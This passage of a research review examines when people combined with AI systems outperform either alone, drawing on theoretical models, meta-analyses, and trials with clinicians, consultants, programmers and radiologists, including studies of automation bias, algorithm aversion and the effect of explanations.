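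Confidence ratings also mattered. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs scored 75 per cent when the model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their habitual errors on particular categories, and 64 per cent when it had none of this information. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up for a partner whose confidence better separates its correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose that a person is right 80 per cent of the time and can choose between two AI systems. The first is also right 80 per cent of the time, but its confidence is only 0.5 standard deviations higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The second is right 75 per cent of the time, but its confidence differs by 2 standard deviations. Their formula gives a combined accuracy of about 83 per cent with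 the first system and 90 per cent with the second.

That calculation assumes that the person's confidence never varies and matches their accuracy, and that a rule always picks the answer more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers tested a version with varying confidence on 4,000 human-machine pairs from the same image data, and its predictions correlated with the observed results at 0.92. But in both studies a program combined the answers, so neither shows that a person looking at the machine's answer would get the same gain.

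### Gains from different kinds of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, group cases into "regimes", such as sharp and blurred scans, instead of looking at individual errors. They give each partner an average loss (a measure of error) in each regime. They assume that the combination's loss in any regime depends only on the partners' losses there and lies between them. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and the two regimes are equally common.

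| | Person's loss | Machine's loss | Weight on the person | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination never beats the better partner within a regime, but it beats both on average because it relies mostly on the machine in regime 1 and mostly on the person in regime 2. With the same weights and average losses but less contrast between the regimes, it can fail to beat both. For example, if the person's losses are 1.00 and 0.50 and the machine's are 0.35 and 0.65, the combined loss is 0.53. This is lower than the person's average loss but higher than the machine's, so the result is human augmentation without synergy.

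Under these assumptions, synergy is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other in every regime, or if the weight on the person is the same everywhere. Donahue and colleagues also give an exact condition for synergy when the machine is better on average. The gap between the partners' average losses, multiplied by the average weight on the person, must be smaller than the covariance between the weight and the machine's disadvantage. This covariance measures how reliably the weight shifts to the person where the machine does relatively badly. In the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the combination beats the machine by 0.05.

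Donahue and colleagues rule out constant weights, which is compatible with a constant weight of 0.14 beating the machine in the weighting formula because the two results concern different sources of gain. Averaging numerical estimates can cancel errors within a single kind of case, so that the combined loss is below both partners' losses. Donahue and colleagues exclude this gain by assuming that the combined loss lies between the two. The gain left in their model comes from relying on the right partner for each kind of case.

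Under the same assumption, a combination with synergy does no better than the person alone in at least one regime, and may do worse. In the example, the loss in regime 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the regimes are groups of patients, the average improves while the second group does worse. Always following the better partner would avoid this, leaving the loss in regime 2 at 0.35 and lowering it to 0.20 in regime 1. When errors cancel, every group can gain. The weights have to vary as if someone recognised which regime each case belongs to, but the model includes no account of how anyone would do so.

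### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is unsafe for two partners to simply follow whichever is more confident, even if both report their confidence honestly and accurately. They assume that both partners are calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the cases to which a partner gives a 70 per cent chance turn out positive. Their proof method yields examples like the following, in which a doctor and a machine estimate the chance that each of 100 patients has a disease.

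| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 22% | ill |
| 5 | 67% | 0% | healthy |
| 35 | 0% | 22% | healthy |
| 10 | 22% | 67% | ill |
| 5 | 0% | 67% | healthy |
| 35 | 22% | 0% | healthy |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 15 patients a 67 per cent chance of being ill, for instance, and 10 of them are. If each partner diagnoses the disease whenever their estimate is above 50 per cent, each diagnoses 85 patients correctly. A combination that follows the more confident partner, the one whose estimate is further from 50 per cent, diagnoses only 80 correctly. For all 20 patients who are ill, the more confident partner is the one with the 22 per cent estimate, so the combination misses them all. Averaging the two estimates produces the same 20 mistakes.

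The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate partner, it must in effect always follow the same partner. The only exception is that it may follow the other partner when that partner is certain, because a calibrated partner who reports exactly 0 or 100 per cent is never wrong. A report of 95 per cent is not enough, because such reports may be right much less often when the other partner disagrees.

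Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that make a gain possible. The first is knowing that the partners' errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, for example, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter if the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. The second is a record of how both partners' reports relate to the truth. With such a record for the 100 patients, anyone could see that a report of 67 per cent from one partner and 22 per cent from the other always meant illness, and could diagnose every patient correctly.

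The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that synergy is rare. A rule that fails on these 100 patients may do well in most hospitals. The theorem also does not cover a person who looks at the scan again, since that person has more information than the two numbers. It applies to yes-or-no answers scored by the number of mistakes. With squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the less accurate partner. The proof does not address questions with more than two possible answers, or cases where the partners name several candidates. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a positive result for the latter. Its method builds a set of likely answers from a human's proposals and an AI's scores, using one threshold to keep answers the human proposed and another to add answers the human left out. The resulting sets outperformed those of either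 partner alone.

Calibration within narrower groups of cases would help, but it requires additional information. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that a system for delegating cases must be calibrated well enough to identify where each partner is the better predictor. For yes-or-no questions, a system that could identify the correct partner in every disagreement would already have the correct answer in those cases.

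### When the machine's quality is uncertain

People often have to use an AI before anyone has a record of its performance on their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be sure of benefiting. The person can compare the AI's predictions with their own, but does not know how closely the AI's follow the truth. The person wants a rule that does at least as well as their own judgement in every situation they consider possible, and better in some. Such a rule must guarantee human augmentation, but it need not achieve synergy.

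If the person knew exactly how both sets of predictions related to the truth, any new information in the AI's predictions would help. Otherwise, the person needs to believe that the AI is at least somewhat informative, and whether a benefit is guaranteed depends on how their errors are correlated. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, a cautious rule is guaranteed to help. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the largest amount of error they might share. Byun and Wilder regard this last case as a step towards automation, since the reason for using the AI is then largely the person's own inaccuracy.

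They compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model released in 2025. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first correlation may be partly due to the events themselves, because an outcome that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues found, which described hidden scores for images. Still, the results don't support the idea that a machine's errors will differ from a person's simply because it is a machine.

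Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors more independent by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct for likely human mistakes or to argue against the obvious view. The contrarian instruction lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the social science experiments, and no other instruction made it negative. Even there, the cautious combination's squared error was only about 6 per cent lower than that of the best human-only forecast. They conclude that developers may need to train models specifically to supply what people lack.

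A person can also lose the gain by misjudging how much evidence the partners share. In Amin and colleagues' model of clues, a person who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts any shared clues twice. Even a weak AI helps if the person already has fewer than half of its clues, but it makes the person's estimates worse if they have more than half. Suppose the person has two-thirds of the AI's clues, and general background knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence. The combination then beats both partners only if the AI's precision (one divided by its error variance) is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. Once the person has more than three-quarters of the AI's clues, the combination cannot beat both partners at any level of AI performance.

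Amin and colleagues infer that if people keep counting evidence twice while AI improves, the AI alone will eventually outperform the combination. In their model, this would never happen if people weighed the evidence correctly. The inference also depends on the AI continuing to find new clues, but in the model it can reach only part of the pool. Their formulas imply that if at least half of the person's clues lie outside that part, even a person who counts the shared clues twice will improve on the AI once it has used every clue it can reach.

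## What experiments on human-AI combinations have found

A theoretical gain from combining people and machines may not improve the final decision. To find out how often it does, researchers have to give people and machines the same cases and compare their scores. Social scientists began comparing experts with formulas in the 1920s, but the early studies did not combine the two.

### Experts against formulas

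In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared two ways of predicting which of 3,000 Illinois offenders would succeed on parole. One was a count of how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured the offender, and the other was the opinion of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier comparison of this kind.

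By 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. After a correction to one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, even though the experts always had the data the formula used and sometimes had more. Meehl practised as a psychotherapist and still thought clinicians were needed. In a presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, he said clinicians had special powers that come from being "an organism like his client", but he did not expect these powers to show in straightforward prediction.

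William Grove and four colleagues later pooled 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, and published the full analysis in 2000. They counted a study as a win for one side if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. In most of the studies the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, and their training and experience made little difference to how they compared with it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common.

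These studies compare a person alone with a formula alone, so they are more relevant to replacement than to collaboration. Some clinicians objected that the comparison was unnecessary because they used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone with a file and a decision to make has to combine the facts by one method or the other. Their reply leaves out two options: showing the clinician the formula's prediction, or using the clinician's impressions as inputs to the formula.

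One study in their own review used arithmetic to combine human judgments. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 ratings, many of them impressionistic judgments of the kind psychiatrists ordinarily make. Across all 343 patients, its predictions were right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for the overall prognoses that the psychiatric staff gave at a conference.

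### The 2024 meta-analysis

Seventy years after Meehl's book, Vaccaro and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier experiments on human-AI combinations. They included a paper only if it reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the differences. Their search of English-language work from January 2020 to June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several conditions or scored the work in several ways.

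Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference into a common unit called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores, with a correction because small samples exaggerate the result:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (combination's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

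N is the total number of participants in the two groups. In the earlier example, the person scores 70 per cent, the machine 80 and the combination 75. With 40 participants and a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 0.49 against the person and −0.49 against the machine. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. One drawback is that g depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same five-point loss against the machine would give a g of −0.98.

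On average, combinations gained 0.64 over humans alone (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74) but lost 0.23 relative to the better of the human or AI alone. The next table gives more detail on the second comparison.

| Comparisons | Number | g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
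| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, participants chose among options or gave a number. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text.

Results varied widely around the overall average, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences between them. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the variance that Vaccaro and colleagues estimated (1.19), then 95 per cent of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and roughly four in ten are positive. Similarly, on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Synergy was therefore fairly common in these experiments, but less likely than not for a task about which nothing else was known.

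### When the person is the stronger partner

Whether the combination achieved synergy depended heavily on which partner did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average effect of +0.39 in the 121 comparisons where the human was stronger and −0.53 in the 249 where the AI was stronger. Weighting these averages by the number of comparisons reproduces the overall figure of −0.23. If the two counts had been reversed, the overall figure would have been about +0.09. The headline result therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the experimenters chose.

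Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The experiments on hotel reviews and bird pictures fit this explanation. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People alone were less accurate than the AI on the reviews, and the combination also did worse than the AI. On the bird pictures, people alone were more accurate than the AI, and the combination did better than either.

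If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and people never changed an answer they shared with it, they must have chosen correctly in about 86 per cent of disagreements to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the birds. By the same estimate, they chose correctly in only about 60 per cent of disagreements on the reviews, and would have been right in 69 per cent by always following the AI.

But the pattern could also arise without any difference in people's ability to judge the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. A person who ignored the AI completely would match the better partner where the person was stronger, and fall short of it by the whole gap between them where the AI was stronger. A person who listened a little, and gained a little from it, would do slightly better than the better partner in the first case and still do worse in the second.

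Three experiments, which produced only four of the 370 comparisons, divided the work in advance instead of letting a person decide on every case. In one, physical therapists corrected the AI's reading of a patient's movements and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists scored 75 per cent alone, the AI 87 and the combination 93. In another, an AI classified the images on which its confidence exceeded its estimate of a person's, and left the rest to people. People scored 67 per cent alone, the AI 75 and the combination 84. In the third, people did better than the AI, but the combination did worse than people alone. An AI drafted summaries for people to edit, and the edited versions earned 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves and 4.7 for the AI's unedited drafts. Editing a mediocre draft may lead to a worse summary than writing one from scratch.

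The better results on creation tasks are harder to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such tasks mix inventive work with routine filling-in, which the AI can take over, but there were only 34 comparisons and the interval for their average includes zero. On these tasks the combination beat the AI by 1.07 on average and the people by only 0.52. The AI was therefore probably the weaker partner in most comparisons, which by itself would favour synergy on any kind of task.

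### Objections to the design

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports on the review by Vaccaro and colleagues in its *Peer Review Information*. The first version pooled only 25 studies and included experiments in which people wrote web-page code with the language model GPT-3. Vaccaro and colleagues widened the review after one referee objected that the narrow choice of years and tasks made it hard to generalise. They removed the GPT-3 experiments after another referee found them a distraction.

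A third referee objected to judging performance by average accuracy, which does not capture rare, disastrous errors. The referee argued that an algorithm often does better than people on average at bail decisions or reading X-rays, but courts and hospitals keep a person involved because they fear those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and recommended measures that give serious errors more weight, but they had to work with the scores that experimenters had reported. The objection assumes that the person catches the disastrous errors, which still needs evidence, since a person can also cause one by overruling a good algorithm.

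In the second round of review, a referee questioned the term "weak synergy", which the revised paper had used for combinations that beat only one partner. The referee pointed out that Google, Word, PowerPoint and nearly every other computing tool since Licklider and Engelbart have helped people work better, but nobody says that Word benefits from the partnership. Vaccaro and colleagues then reserved "synergy" for combinations that beat both partners.

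In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) later re-examined all 74 papers and criticized the experiments for giving participants little chance to learn where the AI was reliable. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answers as they went along.

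Synergy tended to be higher when participants received feedback, averaging an estimated 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, where the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be why the original analysis found no overall benefit from explanations, since a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations.

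*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of the systems were classifiers that predate the strongest language models, so the results may not hold for today's systems. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, there was no working AI, and the experimenters used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which they chose the supposed AI's answers themselves.

### Generative AI and the missing machine-alone arm

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released *AutoAnalysis*, a successor limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents find and read the papers, extract the figures, and repeat the process as new studies appear. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers warn that models from different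 companies may still make the same mistakes.

This time they also included experiments that compared the combination only with the human alone. They found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, and the average gain over humans alone was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), close to the earlier figure. But only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In the 171 comparisons from those experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 on average (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight experiments with extreme results reduces the loss to 0.20.

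The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so generative AI may not have made matters worse. Still, the result will disappoint anyone who expected better machines to bring synergy. In the earlier data, the average effect relative to the better partner had risen from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to +0.11 for papers from the first half of 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues had identified generative AI for creation tasks as an especially promising direction.

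The advantage of having a strong human partner has also faded. With generative AI, combinations beat humans alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was stronger. When the human is the better partner, synergy means beating the human, so the clear gain found in 2024 has not reappeared. Dividing the work between the partners was associated with better results on both measures, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so this is more a lead for new experiments than a finding.

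A study with no machine-alone arm can show human augmentation but can't establish synergy. If consultants do better with an AI than without one, the AI might have done better still on its own. Such a study can still rule synergy out if people do worse with the AI than without it, because the combination has then failed to beat one of the partners.

### Doctors with language models

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because researchers there have often scored the model's own answers. In a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial therefore found neither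 synergy nor clear augmentation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, concludes that a team does not automatically perform well because its model does. Much depends on when doctors consult the model, whether they recognise its mistakes and how much weight they give to its answers.

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study of medical summaries, contrasts Goh's result with that of Daniel McDuff and colleagues, who found that a model helped doctors. McDuff's team gave 20 clinicians about 300 difficult cases from a medical journal and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The correct one appeared in the top ten 36 per cent of the time when clinicians worked unaided, 44 per cent when they could search the internet and 52 per cent when they could use a language model built for the purpose. The model alone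 reached 59 per cent. McDuff's trial therefore showed augmentation, unlike Goh's, but neither showed synergy. McDuff's clinicians had more room to improve, and a tool designed for the job may have been easier to use well.

In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported a second trial, with 92 physicians, on deciding what to do for a patient once the diagnosis is known or suspected. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. They scored about the same as the model alone, even though these decisions involve weighing risks and preferences, where one might have expected physicians to add something the model lacked.

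Larger reviews of clinical work have found similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, the combination did not always beat the model alone. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, reproduced in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* on the HIFA health forum, found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they formed a judgment first.

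"The model alone" is a slightly misleading label in these trials, because researchers wrote the instructions and someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and set them out in a paragraph. A high score therefore shows that the model can reason from a good case description, which is only part of a doctor's work. The comparison between the arms is still fair, because the physicians received the same description.

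### Consultants, product developers and programmers

Business experiments are often larger and closer to real work, but they tend not to test the machine working alone. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first released in 2023, 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group did tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, those with access finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced results that graders rated over 40 per cent higher. On a business problem chosen because the model would mislead them, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to reach the correct answer. The researchers called the uneven boundary between what the model can and cannot do a "jagged frontier".

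The first result shows augmentation but doesn't establish whether there was synergy, because much of the improvement might have been GPT-4's work, lightly edited. The second result rules out synergy on that problem, since the consultants would have done better alone. The researchers chose the problem for its difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often consultants face such problems in their work.

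In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues then tested whether AI can replace a human teammate. Nearly 800 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Individuals with AI thus did at least as well as pairs without it, and adding a second person to an individual with AI made almost no difference to average quality. The experiment can't show how much the first person contributed, because it had no arm in which the AI worked alone.

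In the best-known programming trial, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers in 2025 to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial did not test AI alone, but its result is enough to reject synergy in speed, because developers with AI were slower than developers without it.

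Such results can date quickly, and they have become hard to repeat. In METR's follow-up with newer tools, estimates from early 2026 suggested that AI now saved time, about 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR did not consider them reliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the comparison required, and some held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true saving was larger than the estimate.

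The GPT-3 coding experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cut from their paper tested people alone, GPT-3 alone, and the two together. One referee summarised the results as showing that people and GPT-3 could code effectively together, although each was less efficient separately. The same referee expected GPT-4 to reverse the result by being faster and better than many people on its own, which would mean that the synergy was limited to GPT-3's generation of models.

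### What laboratory tasks leave out

Requiring scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together excludes any task that the human or the AI cannot do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because the excluded tasks may include the best cases for collaboration. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work out together what the problem was, but when an experiment begins with 30 prepared cases, the researchers have already defined the problem.

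Participants and AI also usually see the same information about a case, while at work a person often knows something that nobody entered into the computer. Most laboratory tasks therefore test whether people add skill rather than information. The house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues is an exception. Only the participants saw a photograph, and the combination outperformed both the participants alone and the AI alone.

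Short sessions leave out slower changes, some of which would favour the combination. Berger and colleagues expect people to learn over months where a system fails. People can also lose skills they no longer practise, or stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled figures do not show how collaboration affects learning, skill retention or an organisation's performance in the long run. The figures also do not represent a typical workforce. In the 2024 data, 164 of the 370 comparisons came from crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, and in the 2026 data crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants.

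Most experiments add an AI to a task that stays the same. Malone thinks companies have more to gain from redesigning the whole process than from handing out its existing steps, but a redesign is hard to test in a half-hour experiment. Michelle Vaccaro adds that many organisations overestimate how well their current systems work. She advises them to run randomised comparisons of the person, the AI and the combination on their own work. Most published studies lack one of these three arms.

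## Deciding whom to trust on each case

Combining a person and a machine that make different errors helps only if the right answer is chosen often enough when they disagree. In decision support, the machine gives its answer and a person decides whether to accept it, so the result depends on how well the person judges each answer as it comes. In deferral, a rule assigns each case to either the person or the machine to decide alone, and the rule depends on records of how well each has done on similar cases.

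### Following advice and overruling it

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this perfectly without already knowing the answers, so researchers measure how close people come. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) use two rates: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

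In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person was wrong and the machine right in 16, and the person was right and the machine wrong in 6. Someone who switches to the machine's answer in 12 of the 16 and keeps their own in 4 of the 6 settles 73 per cent of the disagreements correctly and gets 90 cases right overall, the same as the machine. Someone who copies the machine every time also gets 90. Overall accuracy therefore can't distinguish these two people, although only the one who weighs the advice could beat the machine.

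Schemmer's team asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. When the AI explained its advice, participants switched to correct advice more often, but they did not become reliably better at resisting wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it on 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automatic aid that usually warned them of problems but missed a few. Students without the aid responded to about 97 per cent of the problems it missed, while students with it responded to only about 59 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though they could see gauges that contradicted it.

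Professional experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 per cent correctly when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

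A drop of this kind is harder to interpret with a real AI, because the cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays did much worse when the AI was wrong. But clinicians working without AI were about as accurate on those cases, so the wrong advice may have done little harm. Skitka's experiment avoids this problem because it compares people with and without the aid on the same events.

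The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In *Algorithm aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well business students had done from their application records. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice predictions and learned how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. Most participants who had not seen the model make predictions chose it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much less likely to, even if they had also seen it outperform them.

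The experiment offered an all-or-nothing choice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even by a few points. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation": people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Their participants had not watched the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference.

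A hospital cannot correct both tendencies by telling its staff to trust the machine more or to trust it less, because either instruction would help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Whether explanations help

Explanations might help, since a person who sees the machine's reasons could notice when they are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this under conditions that made it more likely for a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. In earlier studies that found benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so trusting it more would raise their scores. Bansal's team chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered reasoning questions from a law school admissions test.

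The AI's advice produced some synergy, but adding explanations brought no gain over showing just the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) pooled experiments and found a similar pattern. People whose AI explained its predictions did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations.

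One account of these results is that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes and an AI's suggested exit. Finding the exit of a hard maze takes effort, but a person can quickly check a highlighted path for walls. When the AI's explanation was a highlighted path, people accepted fewer wrong answers on hard mazes. A list of the words that led an AI to call a review fake doesn't let the reader check the answer in this way.

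*2-Factor Retrieval* reports a medical test of roughly this idea. The system retrieves other X-rays with the same diagnosis and leaves the comparison to the clinician, instead of marking the areas that influenced the AI with a heat map, a common form of explanation for medical images. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw the retrieved X-rays were correct 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw the prediction with no explanation and 50 per cent for those who saw a heat map.

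Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a model's responses to answer factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. Participants relied less on incorrect responses when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, which fits the account based on checking. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggested that explanations may also work better when people learn afterwards which answers were right, but few jobs provide that feedback quickly.

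### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what goes wrong when experts receive advice. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with an AI's predictions added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both. The AI had only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists the kind of private information that supporters of collaboration emphasise.

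For each disease, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored these answers against the averaged judgement of five specialists. Some radiologists assessed the same patient with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier assessment.

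The conditions for synergy were present. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions with theirs was more accurate still. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, which shows that they could use information the AI lacked. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their stated probabilities 18 per cent closer to the AI's.

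The average conceals gains and losses. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and they did harm when it was uncertain. A person who weighed the evidence correctly could not lose on average from extra information, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final belief is a weighted sum:

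log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Someone who updates correctly has b and d both equal to 1 and counts only the information from the AI that their own reading did not already contain. In this model, automation bias means that b is larger than d, and "automation neglect" means that b is smaller than d.

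In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect, and it is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in their model of shared clues.

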